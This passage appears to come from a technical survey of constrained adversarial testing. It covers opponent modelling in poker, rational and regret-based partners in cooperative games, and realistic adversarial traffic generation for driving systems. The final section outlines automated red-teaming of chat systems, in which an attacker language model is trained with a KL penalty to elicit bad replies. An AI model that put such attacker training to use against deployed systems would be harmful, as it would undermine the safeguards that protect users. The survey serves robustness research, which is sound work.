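Full-size poker is too large to solve in full during play, so programs search a few moves ahead and estimate what follows. Earlier methods assumed perfect play beyond that point and so missed mistakes the opponent would make later. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) instead assumes that the modelled opponent keeps its habits to the end of the game. In poker and battleship, this more than doubled the gain against opponents whose mistakes came late.

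They also warn against the shortcut of responding to a fixed blend of the model and ordinary equilibrium play, because a rational opponent who knows that the player is adapting to the model will change its strategy to exploit the adaptation. A victim retrained against a fixed adversary has the same weakness.

Two other recent papers apply the constraint differently. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) penalises both players for diverging from their reference policies, to keep the learned policies within the region that the reference covers. Its second player solves the penalised form of a KL-bounded adversary's problem, but the first player is penalised too, so the result could understate what an unrestricted victim can do. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the adversary removes some of the victim's legal moves in small poker games, and the budget is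 the number of decision points it may affect. The paper does not restrict the opponent's behaviour.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) limits the player's own worst-case loss. The agent starts from equilibrium play and watches for actions that the opponent takes clearly more or less often than equilibrium predicts. It models only the smallest deviation that the evidence supports and computes restricted responses with different values of p. Before using a response, it searches the entire game for the most damaging reply and discards the response if the loss would exceed the limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's profit but cannot push its worst-case loss above the limit.

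Against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, a restricted response with p = 0.5 earned 46% of the best response's profit and was only 6% as exploitable. Across 24 opponents, the agent earned 6.2 times as much as a rule of exploiting fully only after strong evidence, and all its strategies stayed within the budget. A strategy that randomly mixed in a full best response, with the same model and p, had an exploitability of 2.04, compared with 0.15 for the agent.

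The method did worse in a larger version of Leduc, where evidence about each situation built up slowly and the agent confirmed few deviations in short matches. It also depends on an exact search for the worst reply. In a game like sumo, testers have to train an attacker instead, so the attackers' scores against the defended sumo victims are only lower bounds on what a better-tuned attacker could achieve.

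## Cooperative tasks: sabotage, and rationality as another constraint

When the adversary hid its arm, the scratching robot's failure revealed nothing about the robot, because no robot could have reached the itch. Any task with a shared reward has the same problem, because the adversary can always lower the victim's return by refusing to do its part. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines self-sabotage as behaviour in which an optimisation problem leads an agent to act against its own interest in the underlying game. The paper prevents this by requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to some possible partner's policy, but it doesn't limit how far the adversary can depart from ordinary behaviour.

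### Why the lowest reward teaches nothing

Lauffer and colleagues use a small game to explain the problem. The victim chooses A or B, its partner chooses C, D or E, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner that minimises the victim's return always plays E. Every victim then scores −1, so the scores don't distinguish a rigid victim from a flexible one. Training against this partner doesn't help either, because switching from A to B doesn't change the score.

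The same thing happens in larger games. In one test environment, a coin game, two agents collect red and green coins. When they meet, the game draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both agents score 1 point if the colours match. An agent trained against an unrestricted adversary was still scoring zero at the end of training and scored zero against every later attack.

Self-sabotage does less harm when the victim can complete the task alone. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of training an agent to work with unfamiliar partners. One method trained the agent with partners that minimised its return. In a game where two agents gather apples together, that agent collected 19% of the apples with new partners, while agents trained by the other six methods collected 64% to 90%. But the same method came first in a simulated kitchen where each cook can reach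 everything needed to finish a dish.

### Rational with somebody

The rational adversary solves

minimise R(π, ν) over ν, subject to ν ∈ BR(π′) for some policy π′

where π is the actual victim and π′ is any policy that could play in the victim's place. BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′, meaning the policies that earn the adversary its own highest possible return with that partner.

Suppose π′ plays A with probability p. Then C earns p, D earns 1 − p and E earns −1. C is a best response when p is at least one half, and D is a best response when p is at most one half. E is never a best response. If the real victim always plays A, the rational adversary therefore plays D, and the victim scores 0. The victim can learn from this failure, because it would do better by playing B more often. A victim that plays A with probability q scores at worst the smaller of q and 1 − q, so its best defence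 is to play A and B with equal probability, which guarantees 0.5.

In a cooperative task, an adversary that had to play a best response to the actual victim would cooperate and find no weaknesses. In a zero-sum game, this constraint has no effect, because the most damaging opponent is already a best response to the victim.

Between these extremes, a rational adversary can still exploit its victim. In the game of chicken, never swerving is a best response to a driver who always swerves. Lauffer and colleagues find that both rational and unrestricted adversaries do not swerve, which forces the victim to give way.

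But this definition fails to exclude sabotage if some possible partner would ruin the task whatever the adversary does. All the adversary's actions earn the same with that partner, so they all count as best responses. Suppose the victim in the first game had a third action that always gave both players −1. E would then be a best response to a victim that always chose this action, so the constraint would permit E. Likewise, a person who hides their arm would count as rational, because hiding it is a best response to a robot that never moves.

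### How the manipulator works

It is hard to check directly whether a neural network is a best response to some partner. Lauffer and colleagues avoid the check by training an agent that only ever tries to increase its own reward. It practises in a separate copy of the game with a second agent, the manipulator, which takes the victim's place. The manipulator's goal is to make the first agent a bad match for the real victim, but it can only influence that agent through its own play during practice. Each update has four steps:

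1. A copy of the adversary takes one or more learning steps towards cooperating with the manipulator.
2. The updated copy plays with the real victim.
3. The manipulator adjusts its play in the direction that would have lowered the victim's return. This requires calculating how its play affected the copy's learning, a technique called opponent shaping.
4. The adversary itself takes one learning step with the adjusted manipulator.

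In the small game, if the victim always plays A, the manipulator learns to play B. The adversary learns D to match it, and then scores 0 with the victim. The manipulator cannot train the adversary to play E, because E never earns a reward. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

An adversary that has practised only with the manipulator may behave erratically with the victim because the situations are new to it. Lauffer and colleagues therefore give it a little practice with the victim as well, usually weighted at 5% to 20%. This should also close much of the gap in the definition, because the adversary's small incentive to help the victim determines what it learns when its actions make no difference to the manipulator. With too much of this practice, however, the manipulator loses its influence.

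If the victim is also learning, the players' strategies can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Letting the manipulator look several learning steps ahead reduced the cycling, and the victim in the small game settled on an equal mixture.

In experiments with populations of agents, the method took about three times as long as the version without manipulators. It also needs large batches of games because its estimates of how the manipulator affects learning are noisy. There is no proof that the trained adversary ends up fully rational.

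### A cook who walks the other way

Overcooked is a video game that researchers use to study cooperation. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it. Lauffer and colleagues trained an agent with copies of itself in a small kitchen, where it scored 240, but it scored 4.6 with a rational adversary. At the usual 20 points per dish, deliveries fell from 12 per game to about one every four games.

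The victim relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary moved counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Moving counterclockwise also works well in this kitchen, so the victim had a real weakness. The score probably exaggerates how badly the victim would do with a person, who would likely step aside after a few seconds.

The coin game experiment used three attacks against several fixed victims. The first minimised the victim's return with no restriction on the adversary. The second also minimised the victim's return, but required the adversary to be rational. The third kept the rationality requirement and maximised regret, the gap between what another agent could earn with the same partner and what the victim earned. The agents could not see each other's positions.

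| How the victim trained | Score in training | Unrestricted attack | Rational, lowest return | Rational, highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an unrestricted adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational adversary minimising return | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary maximising regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

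The unrestricted attack collected no coins, which made every victim look equally bad. But under the regret attack, the victim that had trained with copies of itself fell to 0.16, while the two that had trained against rational adversaries kept at least 0.72.

The other rational attack, which minimised return, missed the weakness in the first victim. Its score was 0.96, even though the partner that held this victim to 0.16 was also available to it, so its search must have failed. A tester who used only this attack would have rated the most fragile victim in the table as the strongest. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the attack finds weaknesses inconsistently.

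### Secret handshakes

Researchers first encountered self-sabotage when they tried to generate varied training partners. A common method looks for teams that score well among themselves but badly with members of other teams, since this suggests that they use different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes how agents cheat on this measure. In a cooking game, a cook puts a plate in a strange place at the start. A teammate knows to pick it up. If nobody does, the cook can tell that its partner is from another team and wrecks the game, so the two teams score badly together even if they otherwise cook in exactly the same way. In the card game Hanabi, agents deliberately played unplayable cards to end the game early.

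Sarkar and colleagues tried to make handshakes unreliable. In some games, their agents began with a mixture of moves from play with teammates and play with strangers, then had to cooperate from the resulting position. An agent that had seen a failed handshake could no longer be sure that sabotage would be rewarded.

Lauffer and colleagues found that this was not enough. In the small Overcooked kitchen, agents trained this way scored 220 with teammates but 2 with strangers, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser. Agents trained with the rationality constraint scored 240 with both. Incompatible conventions are apparently unnecessary in that kitchen, since a flexible cook can work with a partner who walks in either direction.

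They explain the failure with another small game:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two most different good teams are A with C and B with E. But if the first team plays D instead of C, its score drops by only 0.1 with its own teammate and from 0 to −1 with a stranger who plays B. D is worse than C whatever the other player does, so no rational player would choose it. The players see nothing before they choose, so hiding the partner's identity cannot help.

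An agent can train with sabotaging partners and still cooperate well. When Wang and colleagues tested agents with human proxies in the same kitchen layout, the method of Sarkar and colleagues reached 86% of the proxies' own score, slightly above ROTATE's 84%.

### How rationality compares with a divergence budget

A divergence budget limits how often an adversary acts unusually, while a rationality constraint requires that its behaviour could serve a purpose. The first small game shows the difference. Suppose ordinary partners play C and D equally often and play E by mistake 1% of the time. The table gives the victim's average return with the worst partner of each kind.

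| Partner | Victim always plays A | Victim mixes A and B equally |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| Within a KL budget of 0.1 nats | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Rational | 0 | 0.50 |
| Unrestricted | −1 | −1 |

Against the rigid victim, the budgeted adversary mostly switches from C to D, which exposes the victim's weakness. The flexible victim has no such weakness, so the adversary uses its whole budget on sabotage and raises E from 1% to 8%. No victim could have avoided the resulting loss. A tester should therefore compare the victim's return with the best return any agent could get with the same adversary.

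The rational adversary never plays E, but it ignores how common each convention is. If 99% of people played C, a victim that always played A would do well, yet the rational adversary would still play D and keep the victim's payoff at zero. Under a KL budget, always playing D would take 4.6 nats, so the tester can see that this partner is rare.

Some rational behaviour may never occur. A patient who had adapted perfectly to a robot that always approached from behind might twist their arm backwards to help it. This would be rational, but a robot that approaches from the front may never meet such a patient.

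Requiring partners to be rational also excludes things that people do. A cramp or a tremor does not help any robot reach an itch. Neither does the small arm jerk that sent the robot in He et al. spinning, so a search limited to rational partners would probably have missed one of that study's most worrying failures. The constraint suits tests of conventions, such as who fetches the onions, much better than tests of physical safety around patients.

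A divergence budget requires a reference policy or recordings of behaviour. A rationality constraint requires neither, but it assumes that the game's reward describes what people want. For example, a patient who cares more about comfort than speed may look irrational under a reward that counts only scratching.

### Searching inside a model of partners

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, limit the adversary to partners that a generative model can produce. They trained the model on 100,000 recorded Overcooked games between simulated cooks. It summarises a cook's style in 16 numbers and can generate a cook from any such list. The adversary chooses the 16 numbers but cannot change the model, so it cannot learn a new handshake.

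A KL penalty discourages the adversary from moving far from the ordinary distribution of styles, so the method is closely related to the penalised bounded adversary. By the data-processing inequality, the distribution of the cooks' behaviour diverges no more than the distribution of their styles. But the adversary can only change which kind of cook appears, so it cannot make an otherwise ordinary cook do something strange at the worst moment.

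Chaudhary and colleagues argue that the frozen model can produce only valid, cooperative partners. In their own experiment, however, an adversary that minimised the victim's return found a cook who stood still in a corner. Freezing the model prevents new forms of sabotage, but some of the partners it can already produce are useless.

They therefore used regret, measured as a partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the victim. A cook who stands in a corner scores nothing with either the victim or its copy, so its regret is zero and the adversary looks for a different policy.

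The victim trained alongside the adversary. Forty people recruited online then played one round with the victim and one with each of five other agents. On the more complex of two kitchen layouts, the victim scored 38% higher than the previous best agent, which had trained with partners drawn at random from the same kind of model. On the other layout, their scores did not differ significantly. This suggests that choosing difficult partners helps when a task allows many strategies.

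The reported significance of these results is hard to believe. One p-value on the complex layout is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which 40 people playing one round with each agent could hardly produce, so the tests probably treated related observations as independent. The study also measured how well the trained agent worked with people, which does not show that people resemble the partners the adversary chose.

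### Regret and solvable tasks

Regret does not prevent sabotage by itself. Wang and colleagues show this with a game in which the victim chooses A or B and its partner chooses X or Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

If the victim always plays B, its regret is 0 with X and 1 with Y. A partner that maximises regret therefore plays Y, which also gives every possible victim its lowest return.

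Their solution is to reward the partner for being competent. Let S be the best return that anyone could earn with the partner, and V the return that the victim earns. The simpler version of their objective is

maximise (S − V) + λS

where λ here is the weight on competence. Regret, S − V, is never negative, so a partner with the highest possible competence, S_max, scores at least λS_max. The winning partner must score at least as much. Its V is also no lower than V_min, the worst return that any partner could inflict on the victim. Rearranging gives

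S ≥ (λS_max + V_min)/(1 + λ)

In the game above, S_max is 5 and V_min is 0. With λ = 1, the partner's competence must be at least 2.5, which rules out Y.

The bonus also has a drawback in this example. The victim plays B although A is never worse, and the mistake shows only when a partner plays Y. The competence bonus excludes that partner, and the rationality constraint would too, because X always gives a higher reward than Y. A divergence budget would allow that partner if people sometimes played Y. In one Overcooked kitchen, Wang and colleagues found that moderate competence weights produced the best agents, and that very cooperative partners were less useful for training.

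A partner that is competent when judged from the start of a game can also become useless later. They describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. A partner who keeps their distance can earn a high score with the chef, so the chef counts as competent. Once it stops, it blocks the kitchen and nobody can finish a dish. The rationality constraint has the same weakness, because a best response to a partner who keeps away may do anything in situations that the partner never causes.

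The full ROTATE method therefore measures regret and competence from situations that arise during play, including play with the victim. Wang and colleagues tested it on a five-round game in which either player can end the game with a score of −1. When partners maximised regret measured only from the start of the game, they ended the game this way almost every time in more than a third of possible situations. Adding a strong competence bonus measured from the start still left an average sabotage probability of 0.21. Measuring competence throughout the game reduced that probability to zero.

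Agents trained with ROTATE had the highest average scores with new partners in five of six tasks. Measuring competence only from the start narrowed the gap to ROTATE in four of the six, so the point from which competence is measured may matter less in these tasks than in the five-round game.

Schott and colleagues developed a similar requirement for attacks on a single agent, so that an attacker cannot make a narrow bridge impossible to cross. Let Q be the best return available after an action when there is no attack, and Q_worst the best return available under the strongest attack. Their attacker must leave at least

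Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst)

within reach of an agent that has adapted to the attack. With α = 0.6, a bridge worth 10 points normally and 0 under the strongest attack must still be worth at least 6. The attacker has to be gentle on the bridge but can be much rougher in open ground.

They tested the idea by disturbing the observations of the HalfCheetah runner. The best possible policy for this task is unknown, so they estimated the available return from a slowly updated copy of the agent. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 stayed robust across a wide range of attack strengths, and α = 0.6 worked best. That agent also outperformed agents trained with fixed or random attack strengths, although each result came from only three training runs.

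Schott and colleagues leave tasks with several agents to future work. If applied to a cooperative partner, their rule would limit sabotage but not prevent it. In the first small game, suppose the ordinary partner always plays C. The best possible return is 1 and the worst is −1, so α = 0.6 requires that some victim can still earn 0.2. A partner that plays D 60% of the time and E 40% of the time satisfies this, because a victim that always plays B earns exactly 0.2, but a victim that always plays A earns −0.4.

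### Partners with human reflexes

A simulated person can also be unrealistic by reacting too quickly. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) limit what a partner can perceive and how fast it can act. In their game, two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters.

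Each of their simulated partners sees the game about 100 milliseconds late, and its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect. It must then pause before its next action. It also misses small changes in speed and angle. The smallest change it can detect grows roughly in proportion to the speed or angle itself, as Weber's law describes for human perception. These limits vary slightly between partners.

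Simmons and colleagues compared these partners with 20 people who played the game alone, using 22 measures of how they played. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, the limited partners 1.62 times and unlimited agents 6.12 times. On a combined measure of distance from human play, the limited partners scored 4.12 and the unlimited agents 7.41. Two random halves of the human group typically differed by 1.19, so even the limited partners were easy to distinguish from people. The unlimited agents were closer to people than the limited partners on five of the measures, including how often they left the controls alone.

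An agent trained with the limited partners did about as well with unfamiliar simulated partners as agents trained by two established methods. Its average score was 203 with limited partners and 267 with other kinds, but this is weak evidence of adaptability because every agent scored lowest with the limited partners. A study with 100 people is planned.

None of these partners tries to make the other player fail. Giving an adversary the same delays and perceptual limits would stop it from using impossibly fast reactions to exploit a robot. But they would not prevent sabotage, since a person with slow reflexes can still refuse to help. The limits would therefore work best alongside a divergence budget or a competence requirement.

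## Adversarial drivers and adversarial chat users

Forty recorded runs of one simulated patient are a small sample to use as a reference. Much larger records exist of how people drive and chat online. Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) report in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* that the Waymo Open Motion Dataset alone contains more than 500 hours of driving in several American cities. Researchers can train a model on such records and use it as the reference policy.

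### Steering a traffic model towards a failure

A traffic model uses a map and vehicles' recent positions to predict how each vehicle will move over the next few seconds. It might assign a 97% probability to a car staying in its lane and 0.1% to a sharp cut-in. To test a driving system, researchers load a recorded scene into a simulator and let the system drive one car and an adversary drive another. The adversary starts from the paths the traffic model predicts and favours those that make the system fail. Because the model supplies probabilities, the adversary in principle needs no discriminator.

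*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) comes closest to the definition of a bounded adversary. In its method, ADV-0, the adversary tries to push the driving system's return below a threshold while keeping its KL divergence from the traffic model to at most δ. The paper then replaces the threshold with the return itself, and the solution is exponential tilting of the traffic model. Because the return covers more than crashes, ADV-0 also finds failures such as a car that stalls at a junction.

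ADV-0 approximates the tilted distribution by comparing paths. For each scene, the generator proposes several paths for the attacking car. A quick geometric calculation lays each one over the driving system's recent paths and estimates the return. Training then raises the probability of a more harmful path y relative to a less harmful path y′, by minimising

−ln σ(λ[ln(ν(y)/ρ(y)) − ln(ν(y′)/ρ(y′))]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

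This is direct preference optimisation, a method borrowed from language-model training. Under exponential tilting, λ ln(ν(y)/ρ(y)) equals −R(y) minus a constant that is the same for every path in the scene. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so nobody has to calculate it. λ times the bracket should therefore equal R(y′) − R(y).

The comparisons record only which path is worse for the driver, though, not by how much. The loss therefore keeps falling as the bracket grows, and no finite divergence minimises it. With λ = 0.05, a value that two related methods use, the loss is still 0.05 after training has multiplied the relative odds of the harmful path by e⁶⁰, and a larger factor would lower it further. Short training with small updates probably keeps the adversary much closer to the reference than that, but its divergence then depends on the length of training as well as λ, so ADV-0's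 training does not strictly enforce the divergence budget it states.

In simulated Waymo scenes, a driver trained by reinforcement learning crashed 17% of the time when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 41% of the time against ADV-0. It crashed 37% of the time against CAT, an older method that picks the most collision-prone of the paths a traffic model proposes. A crude rule-based attacker that aims at the driver's own future path raised the crash rate to 70%, so the argument for ADV-0 depends on its realism. ADV-0's paths were less likely under the traffic model than CAT's, but its score on a separate realism penalty was comparable.

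Retraining against ADV-0 made drivers safer. Averaged over six learning algorithms, they crashed in 15.9% of unmodified scenes, compared with 20.9% for drivers that practised only on recordings. On real recordings of high-risk moments, with traffic that reacted to the driver, the near-miss rate was 63% instead of 90%. I would give the last comparison the most weight because no attack generator produced those scenes.

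The paper also offers a guarantee for real traffic:

R(π, real traffic) ≥ R(π, ν) − (γ√2/(1 − γ)) V_max √KL(ν‖ρ)

where V_max is the largest possible value of a state. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of V_max √KL is 140, so the bound becomes uninformative once the divergence passes about 0.00005 nats. The formula also has no term for the gap between the traffic model and real traffic.

### SAGE: one dial instead of many adversaries

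A tester who wants a milder attack from ADV-0 has to train it again. RIGID needed 54 trained adversaries for one frontier. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, get a whole range from two. Their method, SAGE, fine-tunes one copy of a traffic model with 90% of the weight on attacking and 10% on realism, and another copy with the weights reversed. It then averages the parameters of the two networks:

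θ = (1 − w) θ_realistic + w θ_attacking

Any w between 0 and 1 gives a new adversary with no further training. The adversary proposes a set of paths, and SAGE picks the one that scores best for the tester's chosen trade-off.

Nie and colleagues argue that averaging the parameters of two neural networks works here because both networks start from the same model and stay near each other. Under assumptions about the shape of the reward, they prove that the loss from averaging is at most a constant times the squared distance between the two networks. In their tests, averaging parameters gave more realistic attacks at each level of harm than averaging paths. A plausible reason is that the average of a path to the left of a traffic island and a path to the right of it runs over the island.

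In training, SAGE ranks any path that follows the road layout above any path that violates it. Without this rule, the adversary learned to take shortcuts off the road.

The next table compares attacks on a car that replays its recorded path with attacks on a trained driver. The realism penalty measures how far the attacker's behaviour is from natural driving and uses no crash information. A lower penalty is better.

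| Attacker | Crashes with replaying car | Crashes with trained driver | Behavioural realism penalty, trained driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, attack weight 0 | 16% | 11% | 0.33 |
| SAGE, attack weight 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 0.50 |
| SAGE, attack weight 1 | 76% | 28% | 1.47 |
| CAT | 95% | 30% | 8.19 |
| Rule-based | 100% | 66% | 2.18 |

A replaying car can't brake or swerve, so the first column of crashes mostly measures how well the attacker can hit a car that doesn't react. Against the trained driver, SAGE at full strength does nearly as much harm as CAT with a far smaller penalty. The comparison favours SAGE, though, because SAGE was trained to reduce a realism penalty and fine-tuned on the same 370 scenes used for the comparison. On a measure closer to a divergence, the distance between the attackers' accelerations and recorded ones, SAGE at full strength did worse than CAT (2.10 against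 1.54). Nie and colleagues attribute this to rare but coherent manoeuvres. It also means that each path can look smooth while the paths as a group are unlike real traffic. SAGE has no divergence budget, only the same kind of preference loss as ADV-0.

For retraining, Nie and colleagues made the attacks gradually stronger and more frequent. The resulting driver crashed in 31% of SAGE's strongest scenes, compared with 44% for a driver trained without attacks. Against CAT's attacks, it crashed 30.7% of the time and a CAT-trained driver 29.8%, which is no real difference given the spread between runs. Against the rule-based attacker, the driver trained on that attacker crashed 29% of the time and the SAGE-trained driver 33%. But the rule-trained driver completed only 56% of its route, compared with 66% for the SAGE-trained driver. It also drove a third more slowly in SAGE's scenes, so it had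 apparently learned to drive timidly.

### Attacks that a driver can learn from

Timidity is a sensible response to collisions that no driver could avoid. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, try to remove such collisions from training, much as the competence requirement in cooperative games removes partners that nobody can help. Their method, AlignADV, tests each attack on a rule-based expert that knows exactly where every other car will go. An attack counts as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of the route. AlignADV then trains the generator to prefer solvable attacks to unsolvable ones.

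This cut unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, or from about 4% of the total to 0.13%. The attacks stayed dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds. The original 4% rate matters because the attacker chooses from 32 candidate paths. If unsolvable paths were spread evenly, nearly three-quarters of scenes would contain at least one, and an attacker looking for collisions would tend to pick it.

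The expert brakes for threats from the front or side and accelerates away from threats behind, but it doesn't swerve, so a crash that only swerving could prevent counts as unsolvable. It also has perfect foresight, so it can start braking for a cut-in before an ordinary driver could see it coming. A crash that such a driver couldn't avoid may therefore count as solvable.

AlignADV also trains more often on scenes where the driver has a higher predicted chance of failure. To predict whether the driver will succeed in a scene, it records what the current driver does in 149 standard situations and combines this with the driver's intended actions in that scene. The predictions were right 73% of the time. In the tenth of scenes with the highest predicted chance of failure, the driver failed 88.5% of the time.

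| What the driver trained on | Crashes in ordinary scenes | Crashes in attack scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| CAT's attacks | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| Solvable attacks, scenes chosen at random | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Solvable attacks, scenes chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The full method needed 564,000 training steps to bring crashes in ordinary scenes below 16%, while CAT needed 950,000. The separate contribution of solvable attacks is less clear, and choosing the scenes well seems to matter more. The associated drop in crashes, from 16.0% to 14.8%, is about one of the 98 test scenes and is smaller than the variation between training runs.

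Mei and colleagues set no divergence budget, and a scenario's solvability doesn't determine whether it is realistic. A driver might easily avoid a car that zigzags across three lanes for no reason, while an ordinary distracted driver can hit a stationary car that has nowhere to go. Dropping the second case makes sense for training, but a tester estimating how often passengers will be hurt needs to keep it.

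### Likely movements, rules and filters

Another way to keep an attacker plausible is to restrict it to movements that are likely under a traffic model. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a traffic model that works like a language model but predicts the next movement instead of the next word. There are 3,969 possible movements, each a combination of acceleration and turning rate. At each step, the attacker may use only the 20 most likely, and it takes the one that brings it closest to the car under test. A second network, trained on 300,000 simulated interactions, estimates whether the car could still avoid a crash. The attacker ranks movements that would make a crash unavoidable, according to this estimate, below all the others.

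This constraint limits a movement's rank, not its probability, so it is not a divergence budget. When the model is almost sure that a car will go straight, the twentieth most likely movement may have a probability of one in a million. Its probability can never exceed 1/20, so an attacker that always chose it would add at least about 3 nats of divergence per step, or about 48 nats over eight seconds at two choices per second. Hardly anyone would ever drive the resulting path, even though each movement in it was on the list of likely ones.

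Other methods start with samples from a learned model and make them more dangerous. *CCFM* (2026) keeps what the model has learned about realistic traffic and adds constraints that specify the type of collision. Phoolari and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plan for all the cars step by step. During this process, they adjust the plan to reduce collisions and keep cars on the road. To create a dangerous scene, they instead let attackers and defenders take turns adjusting the plan in opposite directions. The size and number of the adjustments determine how far the result departs from the model.

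*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) places an attacking car in contact with the car under test, at a random angle and time, then generates the attacker's path to that collision with a model that predicts traffic backwards in time. It uses simple rules to discard attackers that hardly moved or turned impossibly sharply. The attacker hit its target in 100% of scenes, as expected when every scene is built from a collision. The attackers also ran into other traffic in 39% of cases, more often than those of three older methods. Drivers trained on these scenes crashed in 11% of unmodified test scenes, compared with 14% for drivers trained on recordings alone.

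A KL penalty doesn't by itself make an attack realistic. In *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), the penalty pulls the adversary towards an expert attacker to stabilise early training, and its weight falls as training goes on. A small divergence there would mean that the adversary attacks like the expert, not that it drives like a person.

### What recorded crashes add

Crash records might seem to be a rival to the divergence budget, but the two are closely related. Let p be the probability that ordinary traffic produces a crash in a given scene. For any adversary ν that always crashes,

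KL(ν‖ρ) = KL(ν‖ρ given a crash) + ln(1/p)

The last term, the usual KL divergence required to force a rare event, is fixed, so the adversary with the smallest divergence is ordinary traffic restricted to its crashes, with each type of crash in its natural proportion. A perfect traffic model would already contain this distribution, but real models are trained on few crashes, and crash records can supply the missing data.

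Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, report that drivers in real crashes brake harder as the collision approaches, while the attacking cars in scenes from two older generators mostly kept accelerating. Their new method, CrashSim, finds a recorded crash that fits the scene and steers a traffic model to follow the timing of that crash. They then compare the mix of generated crash types with American crash statistics, using total variation for five broad categories and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for sixteen narrower ones. CrashSim's mix was the closest to the statistics on both measures. Peng and colleagues use these divergences to evaluate the generated crashes, not to limit the attacker's behaviour.

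In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 144 crashes from roughly 1,000 surveillance videos, estimated how the vehicles moved, and labelled each driver's behaviour as safe, neutral or unsafe. They trained a neural network to place similar behaviours close together. To build an attack, their method takes 32 paths from a traffic model, keeps the six that pass closest to the car under test, and picks the one most like known unsafe driving. They added this selection step to CAT and to SEAL, a later attack method.

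The attacks became gentler. Drivers succeeded in 39% of the modified scenes, up from 32% with plain CAT and 33% with plain SEAL. Realism improved a little, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution must be shifted to match another. The distance for acceleration fell from 0.160 to 0.117 with SEAL and from 0.291 to 0.281 with CAT, while the distance for turning barely changed.

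Stoler and colleagues report that retraining raised driving success by an average of 9.2% in relative terms. Success over seven kinds of test rose from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL. Crash rates hardly changed (28.5% to 28.6% with CAT, 31.3% to 30.7% with SEAL), which is odd for a method built on crashes. Nearly all the gain came from drivers leaving the road less often, perhaps because they no longer had to learn wild swerves to escape implausible attackers.

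Recorded crashes are also a limited reference for testing automated cars, because they show how human drivers crash into each other. An automated car may make different mistakes, such as braking for a shadow or misreading a hand signal, and an attacker confined to the patterns in those crashes could miss the situations where such mistakes are dangerous.

| Method | What keeps the attacker realistic | Divergence from ordinary traffic |
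|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | Preference training against a frozen traffic model | States a KL budget, trains with an approximate penalty |
| SAGE | The same kind of training, a realism score and map rules | No budget |
| AlignADV | The same kind of training; solvability is a separate test | No budget |
| SaFeR | The 20 most likely movements at each step | Limits rank, not divergence |
| Adv-BMT | Backward prediction, then rules | Measured afterwards |
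| RCG | Likeness to recorded crashes | Wasserstein distance, measured afterwards |

Computers calculated all the realism scores quoted here from paths, speeds and crash types, and Stoler et al. used no human raters. He et al. at least showed novices their scratching robot's adversaries. The equivalent for driving would be to show experienced drivers a mixture of recorded and generated near-misses and see whether they can tell which is which.

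### Adversarial chat users

In a chat, the other agent is the user and its behaviour is text. Testers can train one language model, the attacker, to write messages that draw bad replies from the system under test. A classifier scores each reply, and worse replies give the attacker more reward. The natural reference is the attacker model before this training, and a KL penalty keeps the attacker close to it.

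The penalty does two jobs, which become visible when the divergence is split in two:

KL(ν‖ρ) = −Σ_x ν(x) ln ρ(x) − H(ν), where H(ν) = −Σ_x ν(x) ln ν(x)

The sums run over all possible messages x. The first term is large when the attacker writes text that is improbable under the reference, such as strings of garbled characters, so penalising it keeps the messages fluent. The entropy H(ν) measures how varied the attacker's messages are. It is subtracted, so more varied messages reduce the penalty.

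Without the penalty, the attacker's reward depends only on the reply. Garbled text that triggers a bad reply earns as much as a question someone might really ask, and an attacker that has found one successful message gains nothing by looking for others. Suppose the reference writes 10,000 different messages equally often and 100 of them cause a failure. Repeating one of the 100 earns the same reward, before the penalty, as using them all equally often, but its divergence is 9.2 nats rather than 4.6. Any penalty therefore favours the varied attacker, which shows the tester 100 failures instead of one.

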